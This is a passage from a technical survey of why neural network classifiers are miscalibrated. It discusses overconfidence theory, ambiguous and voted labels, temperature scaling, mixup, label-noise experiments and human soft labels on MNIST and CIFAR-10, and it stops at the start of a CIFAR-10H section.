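Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that overconfidence occurs even in small models with plenty of data. It is therefore not limited to large networks with enough parameters to fit every training label. They studied logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

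Their setting favours the classifier. The inputs $x$ are random vectors of $d$ independent, normally distributed features, and each label is 1 with probability $\sigma(w_\star^\top x)$ for some true weights $w_\star$. The model therefore has exactly the right form, and it has many more training examples, $n$, than weights, $d$. Bai and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow together with the ratio $d/n$ held at a small value. For every predicted probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1, they proved that

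$$p - \mathbb{P}\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \text{prediction} = p\bigr) \approx C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0.$$

The classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights per training example. Ten times as much data cuts the overconfidence to about a tenth.

The proof compares the estimated weights $\hat{w}$ with the true ones. If $\theta$ is the angle between them and $Z$ is a standard normal variable, the true frequency of label 1 among inputs with prediction $p$ is

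$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|\cos\theta}{\|\hat{w}\|}\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right].$$

Because the classifier learns from a finite sample, it fits some of the random variation in the labels. This turns $\hat{w}$ away from $w_\star$ and leaves it too long for the part of the true signal that it captures. Suppose $w_\star$ has length 2, $\hat{w}$ has length 2.2 and the angle between them is about 18 degrees. When the classifier predicts 0.90, the fraction in the formula is 0.86, which alone lowers the true frequency to 0.87. The random term, which represents the signal that $\hat{w}$ misses, lowers it further to about 0.85. Although that term averages zero, $\sigma$ flattens towards 1, so a downward deviation lowers the frequency more than an equal upward deviation raises it.

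Overconfidence depends partly on the shape of $\sigma$. Bai and colleagues constructed another function, which curves upward just above zero, for which a correctly specified classifier is slightly underconfident at predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Their results also assume training without regularization, and adding it would generally reduce the miscalibration in their model.

Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples matched the formula closely. Bai and colleagues then tested a five-class version on the first five classes of CIFAR-10, using 25,000 training images with 3,072 features each. The classifier was overconfident on the real labels, and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, which guaranteed that the classifier's form was correct.

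The labels in this theory are random, so they are ambiguous. $w_\star$ fixes the amount of ambiguity, but the overconfidence shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The classifier is overconfident because it has too little data to estimate the probabilities accurately.

Noisy labels do more damage when the model has enough weights to fit them all. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analysed logistic regression with at least as many effective features as training examples. The two classes overlap, but some choice of weights separates the training examples perfectly. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and the predictions approach 0 or 1 even where the true probability is 0.7. Wu and colleagues proved that training to convergence leaves a calibration error above a positive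 constant. If gradient descent stops at the right moment, its predictions approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, but the paper's rule for choosing that moment requires knowing the true weights.

However, adding parameters doesn't always worsen calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites results on high-dimensional logistic regression in which calibration is not monotonic in the number of parameters.

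A correction after training can repair the miscalibration that Bai and colleagues describe. In their formula, the true frequency depends only on the prediction $p$, the two lengths and the angle, so a single curve can map every prediction to the right value. In a similar setting, *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) shows how to estimate the angle from data and proves that the resulting correction calibrates a linear classifier. It also gives conditions under which Platt scaling, which adjusts the slope and intercept of the raw output, leads to the same solution. Such corrections work because inputs with the same prediction need the same adjustment, a condition that ambiguous images can break.

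### How voted labels hide ambiguity

Suppose 10% of the images in a test set are ambiguous, with 70% of annotators choosing one class and 30% another, and all annotators agree on the rest. A network classifies every image with confidence 0.99, getting all the clear ones right and always picking the majority class on the ambiguous ones.

Its accuracy depends on the source of the test labels. If each label is the majority vote, the network is right on 100% of images. If each label is the answer of one randomly drawn annotator, the network is right on 70% of the ambiguous images, and its overall accuracy is

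$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97.$$

A second network also has confidence 0.99 everywhere, but its answers on ambiguous images match the human split. It picks the majority class on 70% of them and the minority class on 30%, independently of the drawn annotator's choice. The network and the annotator therefore agree on ambiguous images with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and overall accuracy on drawn labels is $0.9 + 0.058 = 0.958$.

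| | Accuracy, voted labels | Confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy, drawn labels | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the majority class | 100% | −0.010 | 97% | +0.020 |
| Reproduces the 70/30 split | 97% | +0.020 | 95.8% | +0.032 |

With voted labels, the network that always picks the majority label appears slightly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.01 and no confident errors, even though it assigns 99% confidence to answers that 30% of people would reject. With drawn labels, 300 of every 10,000 predictions are confident errors, three times as many as a calibrated network with the same confidence would make.

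ECE measured on drawn labels also understates the problem. The majority-picking network is overconfident by 0.29 on ambiguous images and underconfident by 0.01 on clear ones, but all its predictions fall into the same bin, so the two errors partly cancel and the ECE is 0.02.

Voted labels can even make the best network score worst. A network with confidence 0.70 on the ambiguous images and 1 on the clear ones would match the annotators exactly and have an ECE of zero on drawn labels. On voted labels it would always be right, so its lower confidence on the ambiguous images would count as underconfidence and give it an ECE of 0.03. That is three times the ECE of the majority-picking network with confidence 0.99 everywhere.

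*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) demonstrated this reversal on about 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human judgements of how the second sentence relates to the first. An "oracle" that used the share of annotators who chose each class as that class's probability had an accuracy of 1.00 against voted labels and an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary language model had an accuracy of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.14. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these pairs, so the effect would be smaller on a typical test set.

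Real networks may well reproduce the split among human labellers. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) reports that networks that fit every training label behave roughly like samplers from the label distribution, based in part on an experiment with deliberately mislabelled cats. If 30% of the training images of a certain kind have the minority label, such a network gives that label to about 30% of similar test images. Ambiguity then produces errors that show up even when predictions are scored against voted labels.

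The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much ambiguity would explain real results. The ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 6.21%. Images on which annotators split 70/30 could account for all of that error if they made up about 21% of the test set and the network always picked the majority class, or about 15% if the network's picks followed the same split. Both figures assume that each test label behaves like the answer of one randomly drawn annotator. CIFAR-10's labels don't quite fit this assumption, because labellers only checked whether a photograph matched the search term.

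### Why one temperature cannot repair overlapping classes

Temperature scaling cannot fix the majority-picking network. The network gives every image the same confidence, and temperature scaling divides all the raw outputs by one number, so every image still has the same confidence afterwards. On drawn labels, the temperature with the lowest loss brings confidence down to 0.97, the network's overall accuracy. ECE is then zero, but the network is still overconfident by 0.27 on the ambiguous images and is now underconfident by 0.03 on the clear ones. In a simulation in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), the error that remained after temperature scaling was also mainly on the ambiguous examples.

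Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove a general version of this failure. They give temperature scaling an unrealistic advantage by choosing the temperature using the true label probabilities. They measure miscalibration by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using the network's probabilities instead of the true ones, averaged over all inputs. It is zero only when the two match.

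Their theorem makes two assumptions about the network:

- It interpolates the training data with a clear margin. On each training example, the raw output for the recorded label is more than $\log k$ above every other, where $k$ is the number of classes. The remaining outputs differ from one another by no more than a constant.
- It is locally smooth. Around enough of the training examples in each overlapping region, the raw output for the recorded label changes little within a small distance.

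The classes must also be roughly equal in size, and a fixed proportion of them must each overlap with at least one other class but no more than a constant number. There must also be far more training examples than classes.

The simplest case is a set of overlapping intervals on a line. Inputs from class 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs from class 2 between $\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Classes 3 and 4 form an identical pair further along the line, and so on. An input between $\alpha$ and 1 is equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 2, so the right prediction is 0.5 for each.

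The training data contain only individual labelled points, and many class 1 points in the overlap have no class 2 point very close to them. The network fits each such point with high confidence in class 1, and because the network is smooth, its confidence stays high in a small neighbourhood around the point. Together these neighbourhoods cover a substantial part of the overlap, and in all of them the network gives class 2 too little probability.

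Raising the temperature takes probability away from class 1 but spreads it over all the other classes instead of giving it to class 2. In a simplified case where the raw outputs for every class except class 1 are equal, the best temperature for these inputs gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among the remaining $k-1$ classes. Class 2 then gets 0.056 if there are 10 classes and 0.0005 if there are 1,000. The KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(k-1)$, which is 1.1 for 10 classes and 3.5 for 1,000. The same temperature would also cut confidence to about 0.5 on clear images with similar raw outputs.

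For the intervals, Chidambaram and Ge proved that with high probability over the training data, every network satisfying their assumptions has an average KL divergence of at least the order of

$$\left(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{k}\right)\log k,$$

even at the best possible temperature. They then extended the result to inputs with many dimensions. The bound grows with the overlap, $1-\alpha$, and disappears when the classes no longer overlap. For a fixed overlap it grows like $\log k$, as does the divergence of a random guess that gives every class probability $1/k$. With many classes, the rescaled network is therefore no better than random guessing, up to a constant factor.

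How far this applies to CIFAR-10 is less clear. Chidambaram and Ge trained a ResNeXt-50, a ResNet variant, and found that the largest raw output on its training images averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4. This gap is far larger than the required margin of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. They also found that the margin barely changed at points within a distance of 10 of the training images, roughly the distance to the nearest image of another class. But these checks don't show whether the other outputs are nearly equal. If a network gives "dog" a much higher output than "ship" on a doubtful cat, a higher temperature moves more probability to "dog" than to "ship". The theorem also describes what happens as the number of classes grows, and CIFAR-10 has only ten.

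### How mixup changes the result

Mixup is a training method that replaces individual examples with blends of two. It draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and combines both the images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.6, each pixel in a blend of a 4 and a 9 is 60% of its value in the 4 plus 40% of its value in the 9, and the target is 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9". The original paper, *mixup* (2017), notes that the method approaches ordinary training as the parameter controlling the blending goes to zero.

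Where the intervals overlap, mixup prevents a network from being certain around isolated training points. Any location there lies between many pairs of training points. In some pairs both points are from class 1, in some both are from class 2, and in others there is one from each. The prediction that minimizes the mixup loss at that location averages the blended labels over all these pairs, so both classes get a substantial probability. The ordinary training loss doesn't constrain predictions between training points.

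Chidambaram and Ge proved that the average KL divergence after mixup stays below a constant, regardless of how many classes there are or how much they overlap. In more than one dimension, the lines between pairs of points cover almost none of the space, so the proof uses $d$-Mixup, a version that blends $d+1$ nearby points for inputs with $d$ dimensions. The proof also assumes, among other things, that non-overlapping classes are far apart and that the blends cover nearly all of the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so $d$-Mixup would have to blend 3,073 images at a time. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that two are enough for real networks.

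A constant bound guarantees that the calibration error doesn't grow with the number of classes, but not that it is small. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a simple example in which mixup makes calibration worse. There are two possible inputs, and the positive label occurs 25% of the time for one and 75% for the other. Ordinary logistic regression recovers both frequencies exactly. At that solution, a smaller slope would still lower the mixup loss, so training with mixup gives a flatter curve and underconfident predictions, both closer to 50% than the true frequencies.

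### Experiments with label noise

To test the theory on images, Chidambaram and Ge paired each class with another and changed a share of its training labels to the paired class. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks until they fitted the training labels, using no extra regularization, and held back 10% of the data to fit the temperature. The table compares ordinary training plus temperature scaling with mixup alone, averaged over five runs:

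| Dataset | Labels changed | Loss, ordinary + temperature | Loss, mixup | ECE, ordinary + temperature | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.01 | 0.82 | 0.226 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 3.21 | 1.31 | 0.354 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 | 0.554 | 0.176 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 5.50 | 2.46 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 6.38 | 2.98 | 0.489 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.02 | 3.54 | 0.585 | 0.065 |
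| SVHN | 0% | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| SVHN | 25% | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.207 | 0.089 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.18 | 1.50 | 0.480 | 0.131 |

The ECE of the ordinary networks rose steeply with label noise, and mixup had a lower ECE in every case except SVHN without noise. Mixup's lower loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came partly from its higher accuracy. On SVHN, mixup had a lower loss even though the ordinary networks were more accurate.

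However, the fitted temperatures were almost certainly far from the best ones, so these results don't show that the best temperature fails. An extremely high temperature gives all $k$ classes the same probability, so the loss is $\log k$ on every image, whatever the label. That is 4.61 for CIFAR-100 and 2.30 for the two datasets with ten classes. A well-chosen temperature should do at least about as well, yet six of the nine losses in the table are higher, including the one for CIFAR-100 with its original labels. The same happened in a test with two heavily overlapping clouds of 300-dimensional points, where the loss after temperature scaling was 4.30, while giving both classes equal probability would have produced a loss of 0.69.

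In all nine rows, temperature scaling lowered the loss by about 9%. A temperature of roughly 1.1 would have this effect on a network whose loss comes mostly from very confident errors. It would be odd for such different datasets and noise levels to all need the same temperature, so the fitting procedure probably stopped too early. Finding the best temperature is easy, since Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss has a single minimum whenever the network misclassifies at least one calibration image.

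Chidambaram and Ge offer a different explanation for why temperature scaling helped so little. They point out that earlier studies, including Guo and colleagues', used regularized networks, unlike theirs. This may explain why Chidambaram and Ge's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.23 even without added noise, about five times that of Guo and colleagues' ResNet-110. But it cannot explain a loss worse than a uniform guess would give. The theorem is unaffected because it doesn't rely on these experiments.

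The experiments also don't show which route caused the overconfidence. Changing labels makes the classes overlap, as ambiguity does, but a network that fits the changed labels also makes more errors on test images while its training error stays at zero. The noise therefore increases both the overlap and the generalization gap, and either could have raised the ECE.

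## Controlled experiments that vary the gap or the ambiguity

An experiment has to vary either ambiguity or the generalization gap and hold the other steady to separate their effects. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, kept the same kind of images and labels and varied how much the network overfitted. Nakkiran and Bansal kept the images the same and made some of the labels uncertain. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, used handwritten digits throughout, asked people which ones were ambiguous, and varied whether the training labels recorded those people's doubts.

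### Training ECE plus a calibration gap

Researchers usually compute ECE on test images, but the same formula works on training images. Carrell and colleagues relate the two values:

$$\text{TestECE} \;\le\; \text{TrainECE} + \bigl|\text{TestECE} - \text{TrainECE}\bigr|.$$

They call the last term the calibration generalization gap. The inequality is true of any two numbers that aren't negative, so on its own it reveals nothing about neural networks. It is useful because it splits one question into two: how well calibrated a network is on the images it trained on, and how much of that calibration it loses on new ones. For networks trained with cross-entropy, Carrell and colleagues make two empirical claims:

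- Training ECE is close to zero, even while the network still gets many training images wrong.
- The calibration gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, so $|\text{TestECE} - \text{TrainECE}| \le |\text{TestError} - \text{TrainError}|$.

If both hold, test ECE is at most about equal to the generalization gap. A network with 2% training error and 10% test error could have an ECE of up to about 0.08. A network with 10% error on both sets would make just as many test errors but be nearly calibrated.

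One reason to expect the first claim is that training tends to find easy ways to reduce the loss. Suppose a network has confidence 0.9 on a group of training images but is right on only 80% of them. Lowering those confidences to 0.8 would reduce the training loss. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) uses an inequality that makes this precise for two classes. Its smooth calibration error replaces the bins of ECE with smoothly varying weights. If this error is $\varepsilon$ on a set of examples, some smooth adjustment of the predictions lowers the average squared error on that set by at least $\varepsilon^2$. For a network with a training calibration error of 0.1, such an adjustment would lower the average squared error on the training set by at least 0.01.

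The second claim follows partly from arithmetic. Once a network fits every training label with full confidence, its training error and training ECE are both zero, and the claim reduces to "test ECE is at most test error". The error-rate bound already guarantees this for an overconfident network. The claim is more informative about earlier stages of training, when the network still gets some training images wrong.

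### Reused images against fresh images

Testing both claims required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Carrell and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset with 5 million training images and 1 million test images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a large classifier labelled them. The main experiments used only the "car" and "truck" classes.

One small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, trained for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. A second network of the same design trained on a million different images, each used once, so both networks processed the same number of images in total. Neither used data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes), which would have made the reused images behave more like new ones.

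A classifier supplied the labels, so the same image would always get the same label. Some of the generated vehicles may look ambiguous to people, but the labels contain no human disagreement for a network to memorise. Any ambiguity in the images also affects both networks equally.

The network with reused images went through three stages:

- Early in training, its test error was above 20% but its training and test ECE were both below 0.05.
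- By batch 992 most of its confidences were 0.9 or higher. Test error was still falling, but test ECE had started to rise.
- By batch 4,032 its training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and its test ECE had risen almost to its test error.

In the network with fresh images, training ECE and test ECE both went to zero. The two networks' test ECEs were similar until about batch 500 and then diverged.

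Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks to the end on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Networks trained on fewer images had higher test error, and their ECE rose almost linearly with that error. The network with fresh images kept an ECE of about 0.05 or less over a wide range of test errors. Two networks with the same test error can therefore differ greatly in calibration, depending on whether they have memorised their training images. The comparison is imperfect because it sets snapshots from the middle of one training run against finished networks, but Carrell and colleagues report similar results when they compare only finished ones.

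The second claim also held for several other designs, including ResNets, DenseNets and the older AlexNet, and in a ten-class version with 25,000 training images. Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim always holds and that they don't know exactly where each one fails.

The experiment isolates the generalization gap as a cause of overconfidence. A network can become severely overconfident on small colour pictures of vehicles without any disagreement in the labels, and enough fresh data prevents the overconfidence. However, the experiment doesn't show that ambiguity is harmless, because it didn't vary ambiguity.

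It also suggests why LeNet-5, a small network, had both the most errors and the lowest ECE in Guo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. A small network may misclassify many training images, which would make its generalization gap much smaller than its test error. Confirming this would require the training error as well as the test results.

### Later tests of the two claims

A more recent study supports the main finding, but it suggests that training ECE is more reliably low in finished networks than throughout training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. With one of these, Muon, training ECE ended near zero while test ECE stayed high, as in the network with reused images. But training ECE had started low and risen in the middle of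 training before falling again. It rose when the steps were almost too large for the curvature of the loss, which makes training unstable.

Futami and Nitanda proved a bound corresponding to the decomposition for two classes. With high probability, the smooth calibration error on new data is at most that on the training data plus a term that shrinks with more examples and grows with the flexibility of the model family. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) adds a bound on the training data's smooth calibration error for models trained with a penalty on large weights.

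Neither result proves that the calibration gap stays below the error gap. The extra term depends on everything the model family could fit, not on how much worse one trained network does on new images. For large networks that can fit almost any labels, the term is usually too large to be informative.

### Cats labelled as objects

Nakkiran and Bansal changed the labels instead of the amount of data. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals and objects, and relabelled each cat image in the training set as an object with 30% probability. Since cats are a tenth of the images, this changed about 3% of all labels. They then trained a WideResNet until it fitted every training label, including the false ones.

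The network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects but classified the other animals almost normally, even though its only training labels were "animal" and "object".

A cat in this dataset has a 70% chance of the label "animal", so the best classifier would answer "animal" for every cat. The trained network's answers instead resembled random draws from the labels of similar training images. One plausible explanation is that a network that fits every training label also fits the mislabelled cats, and gives a new cat the label of the training cats it most resembles. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of this for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. It remains a conjecture for neural networks.

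Further tests on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. When training images of airplanes were relabelled as automobiles with probability $p$, the share of test airplanes classified as automobiles stayed close to $p$ as $p$ went from 0 to 1. The best possible classifier would classify no airplanes as automobiles until $p$ reached one half, and all of them after that. In another test, images in each class kept their label with probability 50% and took one of two other labels with probabilities of 20% and 30%. The network's mistakes on test images had nearly the same proportions.

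Uncertain labels can also produce wrong answers on simple grey-level digits. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled 40% of the zeros in MNIST as ones and trained 100 kernel classifiers, which predict from an image's similarity to the training images, each on 5,000 random digits. For a typical test zero, about 60 of the 100 classifiers predicted "0" and about 40 predicted "1". Across all test digits, the distribution of the classifiers' predictions differed from the true label probabilities by only 0.036 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

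The effect has limits:

- A fully connected network did not reproduce it well on CIFAR-10, because it could not reliably tell cats from other animals in the first place.
- A ResNet stopped early did not reproduce it either, because it had not yet fitted the false labels.
- Ensembles behaved more like the best classifier. Taking the most common answer of many networks removes most of the random draws.

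### Whether the wrong answers were confident

Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the predicted class, not the softmax probabilities, so their experiment shows how uncertain training labels become wrong answers on test images, but not whether those answers were confident.

If the network were highly confident, the arithmetic of the 70/30 split would apply to the cats. Its predictions would match equally noisy test labels on only 58% of them, so at a confidence of 0.99 it would be overconfident by 0.41. Chidambaram and Ge did measure probabilities in their label-noise tests, and the ECE of their ordinary networks rose steeply with the noise, so high confidence is plausible here too.

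Noisy labels can also make a classifier underconfident, as *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports for a text classifier. When the classifier was trained on clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% of the training labels replaced at random, its confidence was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below its accuracy. When 20% of labels were instead swapped between easily confused options, it was 7.2 points below.

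The wrong labels probably taught the model to spread its probability across classes. The researchers also fitted the temperature on data with the same wrong labels, which probably lowered confidence further. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single training run, but the contrast suggests that label noise raises confidence above accuracy mainly when a network memorises the noisy labels, and can push confidence below accuracy when it doesn't.

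### How far the cat experiment generalises

Later work gives the conjecture only weak direct support. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks with increasing label noise. Their accuracy fell, but the share of test images they assigned to each class still matched the true share almost exactly. The simplest form of the conjecture predicts this match, but it is an easy test to pass because a network that ignored the noise completely would also produce the right shares.

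Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *What You See is What You Get* that ordinary training often produces networks that behave differently on training and test data. On photographs of celebrities, for example, a standard ResNet was much more accurate on training images of blond men than on test images, and showing it more such images in training hardly helped. They proved that differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the network, keeps its behaviour on training and test data similar, including its calibration. This fits with Carrell and colleagues' results, since a network that cannot depend much on any one example cannot memorise its label.

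Random relabelling also imitates human doubt imperfectly. In the cat experiment, a clear photograph of a cat was as likely to get the wrong label as a blurred one. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) examined CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with new labels from online workers. When researchers take one worker's label per image at random, 17% to 18% of the labels differ from the originals. Many of the wrong labels that networks learned were on groups of similar images close to another class, such as deer that people had labelled "horse". Real ambiguity should therefore produce errors mostly on the deer that look like horses.

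The experiment isolates the effect of uncertain labels on the network's answers, because the images and the network stayed the same. It does not hold the generalization gap constant, because the network still made no training errors while each misclassified test cat added to its test error.

### Digits that people disagree about

Pavlovic and colleagues used human judgements to measure the ambiguity of images they chose from MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced Ambiguous-MNIST, a synthetic set of digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The paper generated them with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and can turn a code back into an image. Mixing the codes of two MNIST digits and decoding the mixture can produce a shape between, say, a 4 and a 9. The paper used a classifier trained on MNIST to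 supply the label probabilities and a model's uncertainty to select the images.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) criticised this selection as circular for testing whether models recognise ambiguity. It also found that the method produced fewer truly ambiguous digits than its own. Pavlovic and colleagues considered the paper's dataset but rejected it because most of its images looked like two overlaid digits rather than natural handwriting.

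The new labels came from 480 annotators from France, Germany and the United States. Each annotator viewed about 70 images and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Each image received about six annotations. Pavlovic and colleagues built a soft label for each image by counting a "yes" as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, scaling each annotator's answers to add up to 1, and averaging them across annotators. For example, an annotator who answered "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributed 0.67 to 4 and 0.33 to 9.

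| | MNIST images | Ambiguous-MNIST images |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators not unanimous | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| Majority label differs from original | about 3% | about 33% |
| Average share of annotators unsure at least once per image | 14% | 42% |

The 39.6% figure overstates how often people disagree about MNIST digits, because Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult ones. They trained a simple network for five passes over the data and chose images from three groups: those it learned easily, those on which its confidence fluctuated, and those it consistently got wrong. The last two groups are rare in MNIST but heavily overrepresented in the sample.

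The threshold for disagreement was also low, since an image counted if even one annotator marked "unsure" for a second digit. On MNIST, annotators who chose a single digit nearly always chose the same one. But the difficult groups don't account for all the disagreement. At least 1,500 of the 2,131 MNIST training images had to be easy, so at most 30% were difficult, which is less than the share with some disagreement.

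### What soft labels changed

Earlier studies of soft labels did not separate two effects of collecting several annotations per image: it records disagreement, but it can also correct wrong labels, and either could improve a network. Pavlovic and colleagues separated them by training the same networks on the original labels, on the new majority vote treated as certain, and on the full soft labels. Moving from the original labels to the majority vote corrects labels, while moving from the majority vote to the soft labels adds only the disagreement, because the most likely class stays the same.

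The table shows their results for LeNet. Accuracy is measured against the new majority label. KL divergence and Brier score compare the network's probabilities with the human soft label, and lower is better for both. "Agreed" images are those that all annotators labeled the same way.

| Images | Training labels | Accuracy, agreed | Accuracy, disputed | KL, agreed | KL, disputed | Brier, disputed |
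|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 93.9% | 73.9% | 0.18 | 2.21 | 0.29 |
| MNIST | New majority | 93.5% | 73.7% | 0.18 | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | Human soft | 95.2% | 76.6% | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Synthetic | 77.7% | 56.3% | 0.53 | 1.61 | 0.33 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | New majority | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Human soft | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

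LeNet normally does much better on MNIST than it did here, where it had only about 2,000 training images and an unusually difficult test set. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower on digits whose labels annotators disagreed on than on those they agreed on. The test labels are majority votes, so ambiguity alone does not make these errors inevitable. Disputed digits are also often badly written, so the 20-point gap reflects both ambiguity and the difficulty of reading poor handwriting.

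The comparison between majority labels and soft labels is better controlled because the images, the network and the most likely class are all the same. On disputed MNIST digits, soft labels cut the KL divergence from 1.66 to 0.67 but raised accuracy by only 3 points. On agreed digits, the KL divergence hardly changed. Soft labels made the network less certain mainly on the disputed digits. Late in training, LeNet's average probability for the majority label of these digits was 0.96 when trained on majority labels and 0.79 when trained on soft labels. For agreed digits, it was 0.99 and 0.96.

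On disputed MNIST digits, correcting labels accounted for about a tenth of the total improvement measured by Brier score and about a third measured by KL divergence. On disputed Ambiguous-MNIST digits, it accounted for more than half by either measure, because so many of the synthetic labels conflicted with what people saw.

Those synthetic labels were also soft, but a classifier produced them. Networks trained on them matched human judgments less closely than networks trained on the human majority vote, so soft labels help only if they spread probability across the classes the way people do.

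Pavlovic and colleagues did not report ECE, and neither KL divergence nor the Brier score measures calibration alone. Accuracy rose by only 3 points, so most of the improvement on disputed MNIST digits must come from better probabilities, but the results don't show how far confidence exceeded accuracy.

The mismatch was worse on MNIST than on Ambiguous-MNIST, even though MNIST is less ambiguous. With majority labels, the KL divergence on disputed images was 1.66 on MNIST and 0.91 on Ambiguous-MNIST, and the Brier score was also worse on MNIST. One possible reason is that similar images in Ambiguous-MNIST often have different majority labels, so the network learns to be less certain about them. MNIST has a few doubtful digits among many clear ones, so the network learns to classify them all with high confidence. If so, calibration depends on how clearly the training labels reflect the ambiguity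 as well as on how much ambiguity there is.

Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used small networks and simple digits, and they warn against applying the results to natural photographs. They saw a similar pattern in the training behaviour of four networks on CIFAR-S, a set of CIFAR-10 images with human soft labels, but describe this as an initial result. Their main comparison isolates the effect of using a single label that hides disagreement.

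### How uncertain labels widen the gap

The generalization gap and label uncertainty are partly linked causes. The cat example shows how one can contribute to the other. If the test labels contain the same 30% noise as the training labels, we can compare two otherwise perfect networks.

The first network trains on the same images repeatedly until it fits every label, so its training error is zero. On 42% of test cats, its prediction differs from the label. Cats are a tenth of the images, so its test error is 4.2% and its generalization gap is 4.2 percentage points. If it assigns probability 1 to every prediction, its ECE is 0.042.

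The second network is trained only on fresh images, so it cannot memorise any label. Its loss is lowest when it gives every cat a probability of 0.7 for "animal" and 0.3 for "object". It therefore predicts "animal" for every cat and is wrong on 30% of them. Its overall error rate is 3% in both training and testing, so the gap is zero, and the network is calibrated. Nakkiran and Bansal likewise expect a large network with unlimited data to learn the true label probabilities.

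| | Consistent labels | Uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Reused images** | Overconfident (measured by Carrell and colleagues) | Wrong answers copy the label noise (measured by Nakkiran and Bansal, without confidence) |
| **Fresh images** | Nearly calibrated (measured by Carrell and colleagues) | Errors but no overconfidence (expected, not tested in these experiments) |

In this example, ambiguity always causes errors but causes overconfidence only in the network that memorises. More data would remove the overconfidence but not the errors.

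That holds only if the labels reflect the uncertainty, as they do when each label is a single person's answer. If every ambiguous image has its majority label instead, even a network trained on unlimited fresh images learns to predict that label with certainty, and a test set with majority labels would not reveal this overconfidence.

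## Human relabelling: how much of CIFAR-10 is ambiguous

Measuring how ambiguous a photograph is requires many people to classify it independently. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected such judgments for all 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph. The judgments for each photograph form its human label distribution.

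### Fifty judgments per photograph

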